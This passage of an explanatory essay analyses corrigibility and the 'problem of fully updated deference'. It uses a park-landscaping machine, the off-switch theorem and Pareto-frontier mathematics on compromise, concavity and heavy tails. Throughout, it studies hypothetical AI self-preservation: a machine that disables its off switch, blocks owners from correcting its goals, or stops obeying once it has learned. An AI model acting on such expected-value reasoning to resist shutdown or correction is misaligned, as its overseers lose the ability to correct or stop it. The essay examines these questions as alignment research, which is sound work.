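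If 14 of the 23 remarks point to the lake and 9 to the meadow, the probability of the lake is about 88%. The machine has finished learning, so it acts exactly as if it had a single fixed utility function, in which a hectare of lake is worth 0.88 and a hectare of meadow 0.12. Covering the whole park with water scores 0.88, while leaving it to the owners still scores 0.6. The machine's remaining doubt affects how it values the outcomes, but gives it no reason to consult anyone.

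A protest changes the machine's beliefs only if it is more likely under one candidate than under another. New protests reopened the question when the machine was planting trees, but they need not do so here. If the machine expects the owners to object to the noise of the diggers whether they want a lake or a meadow, it learns nothing from their objections about which they want.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In each round of a game, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. She sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one. The robot can learn about the weights from her orders, but it doesn't have to obey.

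They prove that the best possible robot acts on the average of its remaining beliefs about the weights, and that it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. They also simulated a simpler robot, which acted on the weights that best fitted its orders, in a game with ten actions and ten features. It became less obedient as it learned. Eventually it followed an order only when the order was the best one, so it would have done the same thing without being told. The more often the person made mistakes, the more the robot gained in the end by ignoring her, although it took longer to learn from her.

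If the person never gives a wrong order, however, the best robot always obeys her, no matter how much it has learned. So learning ends obedience in this game only if the robot can also do better than the person's orders. Yudkowsky's landscaping owners would fall short for a different reason. They know what they want but have only spades. The robot in the game also has less at stake, because nobody can switch it off and it has nothing to gain by resisting.

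### Why the machine protects its meta-utility function

So far, the owners have wanted something on the machine's list. Suppose instead they want a football ground, to which the machine's meta-utility function gives a probability of zero. They might try to correct the function so that the machine could learn about football grounds.

The machine has a reason to stop them, because a football ground is neither a lake nor a meadow and so scores 0 by its existing standards, while its current plan scores 0.72. It would therefore treat the correction as a paperclip machine would treat an attempt to make it produce staples. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that the problem reproduces itself on the meta-level. The machine will revise its beliefs about which candidate is true, but only in ways its meta-utility function already allows.

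Alexander illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so people argue that it should let them switch it off because they will at least use the right colour, even if they may not make many paperclips. The machine asks them for the colour. Once they say red, it no longer has any reason to listen to them. Like the machine in Soares and colleagues' example of opiates and stimulants, it was unsure only about a detail of its goal.

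Milli and colleagues prove a similar result about orders. A robot of the kind they study won't follow even a person's first order if no weights it considers possible would make the ordered action the best one. In their example, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. Whatever the weights, one of the two extreme actions is at least as good as the middle one. If the person orders the middle one, the robot picks one of the extremes instead of concluding that she cares about something else.

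For the same reason, Yudkowsky doesn't think a better meta-utility function would make a machine corrigible. One that led the machine to exactly the right goal would produce a good sovereign, which nobody would need to correct. But if the programmers had left a line of code out of the function, the machine would not let them add it. He expects this to matter because, as of 2017, he knew of no formal proposal for a meta-utility function that would reliably lead a machine to human values.

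### Why the off-switch theorem doesn't prevent this

None of this contradicts the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot never does better by bypassing a rational human. The theorem is about a game in which the human's decision is the only evidence the robot will ever get about its goal, and the robot has no further moves after a refusal. Yudkowsky's machine has other evidence and later moves, and the hotel example shows why each matters.

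Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth 30 to Alice and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, so asking her is worth 18. Now suppose that, if she says no, Rob could look through her past trips and find another hotel, worth 25 to her on average. If her refusal switches Rob off, it can't do this, and asking is still worth 18. If Rob disables the switch first and then asks, it books the first hotel when she says yes and finds another when she says no. This is worth

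0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 = 28.

Rob still gains by asking Alice what she thinks, but it now loses 10 by letting her answer switch it off. In the original game, Rob could use her refusal only by stopping.

Other sources of evidence weaken deference even if there is only one hotel. If Rob could read Alice's messages and find out for certain whether she wanted the hotel, Rob would expect to get 18 without asking her. That is the same as Rob would expect from asking a perfectly rational Alice, and more than Rob would expect from asking an Alice who sometimes makes mistakes.

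Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised both limits. They describe their model as a one-shot decision, leave decisions over many steps to future work, and warn that other sources of information could give a robot a reason to disable its switch. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture", so designers have to consider both how uncertain to make a machine and where else it could learn what the human knows.

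Russell nevertheless thinks that the theorem covers Yudkowsky's case. On Astral Codex Ten, he treats "do nothing, keep observing" as another action that the machine could propose. If the machine isn't certain that people would allow this, it should announce its plan and let them decide. Observation can do harm, for example if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If observation is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asks what the problem is.

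Under Yudkowsky's sixth policy, however, the machine observes so that it can later act without anyone's permission. The theorem would still apply if people judged this whole plan by the machine's score and pressed the switch only when shutdown scored higher. In the park, the plan is worth 0.72 and shutdown is worth 0.6, so such people would let the machine continue, and it would have no need to resist. But the owners are already running for the switch, and the machine has to work out why.

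The owners may know that the plan would go badly, for instance because the diggers would burst a water main. If the plan would then be worth nothing, and the machine gives this explanation a probability of w, the value of its plan falls to 0.72 × (1 − w), and it shuts down if w is more than about 17%. So Russell's argument has some force, since a machine that took people's judgement seriously enough would stop. But the owners may also be running because they don't realise that the machine has given up on the forest, or because they want a football ground. In those cases their decision doesn't track the machine's score, and the theorem no longer applies. The machine may also be able to find out which explanation is right. If it can ask about the water main and then dig around it, it has a reason to ask but not to shut down.

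### What if people repaired the machine?

So far, h has stood for what people would achieve by themselves after a shutdown. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objected that this sets h too low, because people would almost certainly use other AI systems, quite possibly an improved version of the same machine. The machine should therefore compare its own plan with what people could achieve with that help.

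This can reverse the result. Suppose that the owners have an 80% chance of repairing the landscaping machine, and that the delay costs them 5% of the park. If the repair succeeds, they get the right landscape on 95% of it. If it fails, they go back to their spades and manage 60%. Now

h = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88,

which is well above the 0.72 that the machine expects from resisting. It should let them switch it off, even though it could learn a good deal by staying on.

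The size of this effect depends on what the repaired machine would have that the present one couldn't get. If its only advantage were that the owners had told it to dig a lake, they could tell the present machine the same thing without the delay. If reliable evidence were easy to get, the present machine might expect to be right 98% of the time, and it would again do better to resist. The reply is stronger if the machine has a fault it can't find or fix by itself, such as an error in how it reasons, and has some reason to suspect this. The commenter also acknowledges that the machine would have to judge how far to trust its successor.

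It would make that judgement by its own candidates. If it expects the owners to build a more reliable machine for digging lakes and sowing meadows, the prospect of repair raises h. If it learns that they plan to build one that makes football grounds, h falls to zero, because the repaired machine would be better at producing something it considers worthless.

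## What does the argument assume about the available options?

In the park example, the value c of the machine's best compromise was only 0.5. If one landscape had suited everybody, c would have been close to 1, and the machine would have had little to gain from people's knowledge and no reason to let them switch it off.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky rules this out by assuming that no single outcome is close to the best for every candidate utility function. He gives no figure for how close an outcome must be to count.

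Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee deference. The example of paperclips and staples meets it, since an even split is far from the best outcome for either goal, but the machine still doesn't defer. If each additional paperclip counts as much as the last, filling the universe with paperclips alone is worth as much on average as an even split.

*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* (niplav, 2024) asks when it is better to choose an option that does fairly well on two scores over one that does very well on a single score. A forum comment on the post makes the stronger claim that the problem of fully updated deference "also assumes a concave option-set". The comment then ties this concavity to the number of factors in the utility function, which is a separate claim.

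### Bulges and dents

We can plot each possible park as a point on a graph, with its score if the owners want a lake on the horizontal axis and its score if they want a meadow on the vertical axis. The points the machine can reach make up its option set. The outer edge of this set, where neither score can rise unless the other falls, is the Pareto frontier.

The frontier runs from a park that is all lake, at (1, 0), to one that is all meadow, at (0, 1). The points between them depend on how a landscape's score changes with its share of the park. So far the score has been equal to the share, so a lake covering half the park scored half as much as one covering all of it. The score could instead be the square root of the share, if the owners get most of their pleasure from the first few hectares, or the square of the share, if a small lake would dry up every summer and a small meadow would lose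 its wildflowers. The table gives the lake score first and the meadow score second.

| Division of the park | Square root | Share | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lake | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Three-quarters lake | 0.87, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.06 |
| Half and half | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| All meadow | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

With square roots, the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges outward, and niplav calls an option set like this convex. With shares, the frontier is a straight line. With squares, it curves inward, and the option set is concave. Usage of these terms varies. Some economists call a frontier concave when it bulges outward, and even niplav recommends "a concave disposition" in the cases where compromise works well.

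If the machine gives the lake a probability of p, a park with scores x and y has an expected score of px + (1 − p)y. Points with the same expected score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. The best park is the last point in the option set that this line touches as it moves outward. On the quarter circle, that point is somewhere along the curve, but on the frontier that caves inward, it can only be one of the ends.

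The half-and-half park in the last column is worth 0.25 for every value of p, while the better of the two extremes is always worth at least 0.5. So the machine would never choose the half-and-half park, whatever it believed about the owners. Yet that park is on the Pareto frontier, because no other park beats it on both scores.

Engineers encounter this problem when they use weighted sums to find good designs. In lecture notes for a course at MIT, de Weck and Willcox warn that the method cannot find designs on the parts of a frontier that curve inward, and that evenly spaced weights often produce designs clustered on a few stretches of it. *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* describes how to search the stretches that the ordinary method misses. An engineer can switch to such a method because the weighted sum was only a tool for finding designs. An agent that maximises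 expected utility has the weighted sum as its goal, so it has no reason to look for designs on the inward-curving parts.

The shape of the frontier also determines how sharply the machine's choice responds to its beliefs. If the probability of the lake rises from 49% to 51%, the best share of lake on the quarter circle rises from 48% of the park to 52%. With squares, the same change makes the machine switch from sowing the whole park to flooding it. This switch makes almost no difference to the machine's expected score, which is 0.51 both before and after. But the owners want one or the other, so for them the result goes from worthless to perfect or the reverse.

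Armstrong (2019) draws the same contrast in *When Goodharting is optimal*. ("Goodharting" means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what its designers cared about.) A small error has a small effect if the frontier is rounded, but is likely to push the outcome to one end of the frontier or the other if it is flat.

A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* expects many real frontiers to bulge outward in some places and cave in at others, in which case the bulges will usually stop an agent from giving everything to one goal. Suppose the machine has five plans for the park, with scores of (1, 0), (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6), (0.5, 0.8) and (0, 1). The middle plan lies in a dent, so the machine never picks it, and its choice jumps from the fourth plan to the second as the probability of the lake passes 50%. Both of those plans are compromises, and the machine doesn't flood the whole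 park until it is about 71% sure that the owners want a lake.

### The shape depends on the scoring

The machine's diggers can do the same things in every column of the table, and only the value of a small lake or a small meadow differs. Whether an option set is concave therefore depends on both the utility functions and what is physically possible. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* makes a related point, that a non-linear utility function can make compromises more or less sensible.

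The units matter too. Suppose that a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 30,000 staples, and that the machine scores each candidate by counting items. If it thinks the two candidates are equally likely, it will make only staples, and it won't switch to paperclips until it is about 97% sure that they are the right goal. Scaling up one candidate's scores has the same effect on the machine's choice as giving that candidate more weight. It stretches the graph, but it can't turn a bulge into a dent. Measuring each candidate against its own best attainable result, as c, h and q do, removes this distortion.

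### Why tossing a coin doesn't help

When compromises are bad, the machine could toss a coin between the lake and the meadow. Each candidate's expected score would then be 0.5, twice its score for the half-and-half park in the last column of the table. On the graph, the coin toss lies halfway along the straight line between the two extremes, well outside the dent.

However, tossing the coin never gives the machine itself a higher expected score than choosing the better extreme, because a toss is worth the average of the two. If the lake has a probability of 51%, flooding the park is worth 0.51, sowing it is worth 0.49 and tossing the coin is worth 0.50. At exactly 50%, all three are worth the same. The park also still ends up all lake or all meadow, whichever way the coin lands.

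The extremes also limit the harm a dent can do, because however deep it is, the machine can choose an end of the frontier instead of a compromise inside the dent. Making the half-and-half park worse therefore doesn't lower c below its value on a straight frontier.

### Sharing one budget among many goals

For most of this argument, the park example has had two remaining candidates, but a real machine might have many. The calculations below are derived from the definitions of c, h and q, not taken from a published result.

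Suppose that a machine has n equally likely candidates and one budget, which could be land, steel or time. Whatever it spends on one goal does nothing for the others. If it spends a share b of the budget on a goal, that goal's score is f(b), and spending the whole budget gives a score of 1. Then c is the largest value that the machine can get for

(1/n) × [f(b₁) + f(b₂) + … + f(bₙ)],

where the shares b₁ to bₙ add up to 1.

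If returns are constant, so that f(b) = b, the sum in the brackets is always 1. Then c is 1/n however the machine divides its budget.

If returns diminish, with f(b) = √b, spending does more good on goals that have received less, so the best plan is to split the budget equally. Each goal then gets 1/n of the budget and scores √(1/n), so c = 1/√n.

If returns increase, with f(b) = b², the machine gains by moving money to whichever goal already has the most, until one goal has all of it. That goal scores 1 and the rest score 0, so c is again 1/n, but now the machine can reach that value only by giving all the money to one goal. An equal split would make c equal to 1/n², which for a hundred goals is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

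The table also includes a case in which returns diminish much faster, with f(b) equal to the tenth root of b. In that case, half the budget gives a score of 0.93.

| Number of goals | c, tenth root | c, square root | c, constant or increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Adding goals lowers c in every column, including those where the frontier bulges outward. With square roots and three goals, for example, the frontier is part of a sphere with a radius of 1, so the even compromise scores only 0.58 on each goal. If people could achieve 0.6 by themselves, they would do better than this compromise. With tenth roots, there would have to be at least 166 goals before 0.6 beat the even compromise.

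A long list of goals has this effect only if the machine assigns substantial probability to many of them. When the probabilities are unequal, constant returns make c the probability of the most likely candidate, while square roots make it the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. If one candidate out of a hundred has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest, c is about 0.90 in both cases. The shape of the frontier therefore matters less as the machine learns. For example, a machine that is 88% sure of the lake can expect 0.88 on the straight frontier and 0.89 on the quarter circle.

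The argument also requires the goals to conflict over much of the score. Suppose the machine is certain that the owners want a lake and unsure only what colour to paint the boathouse, so that all the candidates agree about nine-tenths of the score. Then c is 0.9 + 0.1/n, which stays above 0.9 for any number of colours. Yudkowsky therefore asks for a wide variety of dissimilar candidates, not just a large number of them.

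### Is concavity needed?

When the goals share a budget in this way, a concave option set is enough to meet Yudkowsky's condition. An outcome's scores add up to 1 on a straight frontier, and to 1 or less on one that caves inward, so at least one of the n candidates must score 1/n or lower.

But the frontier doesn't have to be concave. With square-root returns and a hundred goals, the frontier bulges outward, yet every outcome leaves at least one candidate with a score of 0.1 or lower. Yudkowsky's example of paperclips and staples has a straight frontier, which the commenter on Armstrong's post counts as concave. If the claim about fully updated deference uses the word the same way, it fits the paperclips and staples but not the hundred goals.

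When goals overlap, the machine may have almost no use for the owners' knowledge even if the frontier caves inward. Suppose the owners want a lake either two metres deep or three, and the machine considers both equally likely. The depth they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.9. Pond liners come in only these two sizes, so a lake of any depth in between leaks and is worth 0.85 either way. The machine can dig to either depth and expect 0.95, so learning which one the owners want would add only 0.05.

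Antagonistic goals have the opposite effect. Armstrong expects flat frontiers more often between such goals, for example keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism (the view that only reducing suffering matters), than between goals that just compete for resources. If flooding the park were as bad for owners who want a meadow as it is good for owners who want a lake, and making it a meadow had the reverse effect, both extremes would be worth ½ − ½ = 0. With only two candidates, neither extreme would then be better than leaving the park alone.

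So the argument needs a low c, and a concave option set is only one of several ways to get it. Yudkowsky introduces his condition while explaining why a machine might defer, before he raises his objection. A low c is a premise of the plan he is criticising, because a machine that can't learn will shut down only if h is greater than c, so rejecting that premise does not make the plan work.

Suppose that h is 0.6 and the machine has two candidates. On the quarter circle, c is 0.71, so the machine ignores the owners' attempt to stop it even if it will learn nothing more about what they want. On a straight frontier, c is 0.5, so it resists only if it expects to learn enough to make resisting worthwhile. Deference can fail in both cases, but only the failure on the straight frontier depends on learning, so only that failure is the problem of fully updated deference.

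When ignorance of its true goal gives the machine a low c, the machine is more willing to leave matters to people, but it also has more to gain from learning what they know. If it could learn that goal without giving anything up, its expected score would rise from c to 1. That is a gain of 0.29 on the quarter circle with two goals, 0.5 on the straight frontier with two, and 0.99 on the straight frontier with a hundred.

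How much of this gain the machine can get depends on how reliably people answer its questions. Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one goal out of a million. If the delay for each answer loses half a percent of the park's value, as in the earlier example, all twenty lose 10%, so q is 0.9 while c is one in a million. But if each answer is right only 60% of the time, the machine needs more than 200 of them to be fairly sure of one goal out of just a hundred. The delay would then use up the park's entire value, and the machine would do better to shut down. Extra candidates can therefore protect deference, but mainly when evidence is poor.

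### People face the same returns

Keeping h at 0.6 for every shape of frontier leaves something out. The owners have only spades, so they can landscape only 60% of the park, and the value of that 60% depends on the same returns that apply to the machine. With square roots it is worth 0.77, and with squares it is worth 0.36. For two equally likely candidates, and a machine that expects to be right 80% of the time after learning, the values are:

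| Returns | c: act now | h: leave it to the owners | q: resist and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Square | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The machine now ignores the owners from the start in the bottom row, where the option set is concave. Concavity doesn't lower c, because the machine can still choose an extreme, but it lowers h, because an unfinished lake is worth so little. In the other two rows, the machine would shut down if it couldn't learn. So concavity can make the machine less deferential even before the machine considers what it might learn. Whether it does depends on why people fall short. If they could landscape the whole park but did it somewhat badly, h might be 0.6 in every row, and the machine would ignore them only in the quarter-circle row.

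A few more candidates are enough to change the bottom row. With three, c falls to 0.33, below the owners' 0.36. With a hundred, c is at most 0.1 for all three kinds of returns, while h is at least 0.36. A machine with that many dissimilar goals would therefore defer on any of these frontiers if it couldn't learn, so whether it resists depends on how easily it can find out what the owners want.

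## Do more factors make compromise worse?

According to the comment that describes the option set in the problem of fully updated deference as concave, the concavity is "proportional to the number of independent-ish factors in your utility function". If so, compromise would be worse for a goal with twenty factors than for one with four. The comment includes no derivation, but fairly simple calculations can test the claim.

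This claim differs from the earlier result that extra candidates lower c, because it concerns the factors within a single candidate. Suppose the landscaping machine has learned for certain that the owners want a lake, so it has only one candidate left. That candidate can still have many factors, such as clear water, wildlife, shade and low upkeep, which all count at once. The machine's options are the designs it can choose from, and there may be a million of them. Evidence about the owners can rule out candidates without removing any factors from the true goal.

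If a machine knows its goal, its c is 1 however many factors the goal has, because it can pick the best lake straight away. So the number of factors can't create the problem of fully updated deference by itself. It might still affect whether the machine picks a lake that is good in every respect or one with superb water and little else.

### Two factors and a million options

*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* simulates choices with two factors. Its example is a choice between ways of helping wild animals, each scored for popularity and effectiveness. When both scores are normally distributed, the frontier of the option set bulges outward, and niplav would look for something that does well on both, such as sterilising stray dogs. When both are lognormal, the frontier curves inward. (A score is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, which makes most scores small and a few enormous.) When one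 score is normal and the other lognormal, the frontier looks almost straight.

A calculation with a million options gives the same three shapes. The highest of N normal scores is on average about (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). For a million options, this is 4.87. If the two factors are independent, the option with the highest score on one will probably score near the mean, 0, on the other.

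The sum of two independent normal scores is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2. The best total is therefore √2 × 4.87, or 6.9, and the option that achieves it scores about 3.44 on each factor.

Replacing every score z with e^z makes the scores lognormal. This doesn't change which of two options is better on any factor, so the Pareto frontier contains the same options. But it stretches high scores far more than middling ones.

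| Scores | Best on one factor | Compromise | Compromise as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 4.87 and 0 | 3.44 and 3.44 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both lognormal | 130 and 1 | 31 and 31 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| One of each | 4.87 and 1, or 0 and 130 | 3.44 and 31 | 0.71 and 0.24 |

In the last row, the two shares add up to 0.95. They would add up to 1 on a straight line, so "almost linear" is a fair description.

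An agent that adds up its factors would choose the compromise in the top row, where the compromise is worth 6.9 and the specialist is worth 4.9. In the middle row it would choose the specialist, which is worth 131, over the compromise, which is worth 62. Not every lognormal distribution favours the specialist, though. If the scores were e^(z/4), which is still lognormal but much less spread out, the compromise would be worth 4.7 and the specialist 4.4.

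One commenter objects that niplav's simulation assumes we can't convert popularity into effectiveness, yet drawing both on one chart already means choosing a scale for each, and other scales could change the chart and the conclusion. The objection is partly right, because taking logarithms can change whether the frontier bulges outward or caves inward, though changing the units can't. To tell whether the frontier caves inward, we would need to know whether the most effective option is 130 times as good as a typical one or only 4.87 points better (the natural logarithm of 130).

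An agent with a utility function doesn't have this difficulty, because the function fixes the scale of every factor. The commenter thinks fat tails discourage compromise for such an agent too, at least if its utility is roughly linear in both scores. If popularity above some level added no utility, popularity's contribution to utility would no longer have a fat tail.

### Being good at everything

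The comment about the number of factors makes its claim under the heading "conjunctive search", which suggests searching for something that meets several requirements at once. On this reading, the claim is about how hard it is to excel at everything.

Suppose the machine wants a lake design that is in the top fraction p on every one of n independent factors. A design chosen at random has a chance of p to the power n of qualifying. Among a million designs, the machine can expect to find one that qualifies if

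1,000,000 × pⁿ = 1, so p = 10^(−6/n).

With three factors, the best attainable p is 1%. With six it is 10%, and with twenty it is 50%, so a machine that searches a million designs can expect to find only one that is better than the median on all twenty. More searching helps very little. To find a design in the top 10% on all twenty factors, the machine would have to search about 10²⁰ designs. A livestock breeder has the same difficulty. If he keeps a tenth of his animals and sets the same standard for eight independent traits, he can require only that each animal be in the top three-quarters on every trait.

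So the commenter is right that each extra factor makes it harder to excel at all of them. But this result depends only on how the designs rank on each factor, so it is the same for normal, lognormal or any other scores. The number of designs on the Pareto frontier also depends only on rankings. With a million designs, it is about 14 for two independent factors and about 104 for three, whether the frontier curves outward or inward. To tell whether the machine would do better to specialise, we need to know how much it gains from an extreme score.

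### Normal scores favour the all-rounder

Suppose the lake has four independent factors with normally distributed scores, and the machine adds the scores up. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, the expected best score scales with the standard deviation. The sum of four scores has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, so the best total is about 9.7, an average of 2.4 on each factor. The design with the clearest water scores 4.9 for clarity and about 0 on the other three factors, an average of only 1.2. The machine therefore picks the design with the best total and doesn't neglect any of the factors.

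This happens because a design is much more likely to score well on several factors than extraordinarily well on one. A design has about a one in a billion chance of scoring above 6 on a given factor. Its chance of scoring above 3 on both of two given factors, for a total above 6, is about one in 550,000.

With n factors, the all-rounder's total is √n × 4.87, while the specialist's stays close to 4.87. The all-rounder is worth twice as much as the specialist with four factors and about four and a half times as much with twenty. If scores are normally distributed, more factors make compromise better compared with specialising, the opposite of the claim.

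Even so, the all-rounder's average score per factor falls as factors are added. With twenty, it is only about 1.1. Individual scores vary around this average, so two or three of the twenty will probably be below the mean for all designs. Those factors still count in the machine's utility function, but no design among the million scores well enough on both them and the others.

### Heavy tails favour the specialist

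The result reverses if very high scores are common enough. Suppose each factor's scores follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a score above x falls as a power of x. If the lowest score is 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, one score in a thousand is above 10 and one in a million is above 100. The mean is 1.5.

A million designs scored on four factors have four million scores between them, and the highest is typically about 159. The other three scores of that design will add about 4.5, so a single factor supplies about 97% of its total. By comparison, the design with the highest minimum score would score about 3.2 on its weakest factor and about 19 in total. An agent that adds up its factors will therefore choose the design with one very high score by a wide margin.

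Probability theorists call this the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for independent scores from the same fat-tailed distribution. When x is large,

P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(the largest of them > x).

In other words, an exceptionally large sum nearly always comes from one exceptionally large term. In the example, a design can reach a total of 100 by scoring above 100 on any one of its four factors, which happens about 4 times in a million. It could also reach 100 by scoring above 50 on two factors, but this is about 10,000 times less likely.

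The principle doesn't require many terms, so it can apply to a goal with only a few factors. Vezzani and colleagues point out that it holds for Pareto distributions with any exponent, including those for which the central limit theorem makes ordinary sums look like a bell curve. Both can hold because the theorem describes the middle of the sum's distribution, while the principle describes the rare events far out in the tail, which an agent finds when it picks the best of a million options.

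Mathematicians define the principle in different ways (*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, 2015), but the definitions share the idea that a large sum most likely contains one large term. Some mathematicians use the name only for subexponential distributions, a class of heavy-tailed distributions.

With more factors, the biggest one dominates slightly less, but the machine still picks the specialist. If there are twenty factors, the highest score is typically about 271 and the other nineteen together add about 28, so one factor supplies 90% of the total instead of 97%.

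### Is the concavity proportional to the number of factors?

The normal and Pareto cases differ in their tails, and a single family of distributions shows how the tail sets the shape. In a Weibull distribution, the chance of a score above x is e^(−x^β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. Nolde and Wadsworth (2020), in *Connections between representations for multivariate extremes*, report that a large sample of options with two independent Weibull scores fills out the region

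x^β + y^β ≤ 1,

where 1 is the best score on each factor. The frontier is a quarter circle if β is 2, a straight line if β is 1, and an inward curve if β is ½. These are exactly the three frontiers that the park had under square-root, constant and square returns.

Fisher (1969), in *Limiting Sets and Convex Hulls of Samples from Product Measures*, found all the possible limiting shapes of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the sample. The rubber band passes over any dent in the sample's edge, and an agent that adds up its factors likewise skips the options that lie in a dent.

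With n factors, the formula becomes a sum of n terms. An even compromise scores n^(−1/β) on each factor, for a total of n^(1 − 1/β). A specialist scores 1 on one factor and, on this scale, close to 0 on the rest. The table gives the compromise's total, so a number above 1 means the compromise outscores the specialist.

| β | 2 factors | 4 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (light tail) | 1.41 | 2 | 4.47 |
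| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ (heavy tail) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Adding factors never changes whether compromising or specialising does better. It increases the advantage of compromise if the tails are light and the penalty for compromise if they are heavy. When β is ½, the specialist beats the even compromise by a factor of exactly n, so the commenter's "proportional" is accurate for that tail. When β is ⅓, the penalty would grow with the square of n.

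These shapes are limits for very large samples, and an agent that searches less may not have reached them. With a hundred factors and the Pareto scores used above, the best of 100 designs is likely to beat the average total by roughly 20, and many small gains could produce that about as easily as one big one. Among a million designs, many small gains would add about 42 and one big score about 460. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) works out where this changeover happens for certain heavy-tailed distributions. So a more powerful search can lead an agent with the same goal to choose a design that scores very high on one factor over one that does slightly better on many.

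Poor judgement, by contrast, reduces the advantage of specialising. In the comments on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a reader comparing ways to reduce biological risks doubted that anyone could tell a 70th-percentile intervention from a 99th-percentile one. niplav suggested modelling such a person as picking at random from, say, the top 30%. Options in the top 30% on both of two independent factors make up 9% of the total, so a fair comparison is with the top 9% on one factor. With normal scores, a random pick from the first group has an average total score of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for the second. With lognormal scores, the averages are 7.5 and 8.4, so specialising is still better, but only by about 11%, whereas someone who could find the very best of a million options would more than double their score by specialising. niplav also doubted that people who try to pick from the overlap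 would succeed.

Whether real factors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Another commenter notes that adding many random quantities tends to produce a normal distribution, and multiplying them a lognormal one. niplav replies that the cost-effectiveness of charities seems weakly lognormal and guesses, without much evidence, that markets are closer to normal. A lake's wildlife might depend on the product of its depth, cleanness and planting, since a failure in any of them would ruin it. Even so, the wildlife factor would have a thin tail if the owners hardly cared whether there were fifty species or five hundred.

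### Factors that rise and fall together

The calculations so far assume independent factors, but the commenter's "independent-ish" allows for some overlap. If clear water also attracts wildlife, a design that scores well on water clarity will tend to score well on wildlife too, so the two count as fewer than two independent factors.

For normal scores we can say how many. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ, the best all-rounder scores as much on each factor as it would if there were only

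n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty factors with a correlation of 0.1 behave like about seven, and the all-rounder's average rises from 1.1 to 1.8. With a correlation of 0.5 they behave like fewer than two, and its average is 3.5. However many factors the goal has, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a long list of related factors may add very little difficulty.

Conflict between factors raises the effective number above the actual number. If deep shade is bad for water plants and the correlation between the two scores is −0.5, the formula gives two factors an effective number of four.

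Correlation can also change the shape of the frontier. *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models* (2026) gives the limiting shape for two scores that have exponential tails and are linked in the way correlated normal variables are. Exponential tails are the straight-line case in the table above. Setting the two scores equal in the paper's formula shows that an even compromise reaches (1 + ρ)/2 of the best possible score on each factor. This is 50% if the factors are independent and 95% if ρ is 0.9, so strong correlation makes the straight frontier bulge well outward.

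Even a strong correlation between factors doesn't make one design the best on all of them. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the tallest basketball player isn't the best one, although height clearly helps. Similarly, the lake with the clearest water probably has good wildlife, but another lake probably has better.

With heavy tails, the answer depends on whether the enormous scores occur together. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) investigates how dependent the terms can be before the principle of the single big jump fails. It notes that the principle clearly fails if two terms are always equal, since both then contribute equally to a large total. If clear water and wildlife always had the same score, a machine that specialised in one would score equally well on the other.

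### When the machine doesn't know which factors count

The number of factors does affect deference if the machine is unsure which of them belong in its goal. Suppose exactly ten of twenty independent factors matter to the owners, and the machine considers every set of ten equally likely. There are 184,756 such sets, each a candidate utility function. With that many unrelated goals sharing one budget, c would be about 0.002 even on the frontier that bulges outward.

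But these candidates overlap. With normal scores, the machine's best plan is the all-rounder, which scores about 1.09 on each factor and so about 10.9 in total on the ten that count. If it had known which ten counted, it could have found a design worth √10 × 4.87, or 15.4. So c is about 10.9/15.4, or 0.71, the same as for two unrelated candidates on the quarter circle.

With the Pareto scores, the machine picks the design with the highest score on any single factor. Half the time, that factor is one of the ten the owners care about, and they get about the best lake possible. The other half, they get a mediocre one, so c is only a little over 0.5. The machine therefore has more to gain from finding out what the owners want when the tails are heavy.

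## When does an agent pursue only some of its factors, and what is lost?

An agent can spend nothing on some of its factors even when they all count equally and none of them has heavy tails. Suppose the owners of the park want ten things from their lake, such as clear water, frogs and a place to swim. Each is worth 1 point if it gets at least a quarter of the machine's budget and nothing otherwise. An equal split gives each factor a tenth of the budget and scores 0. The best plan spends a quarter on each of four factors and nothing on the other six, and scores 4.

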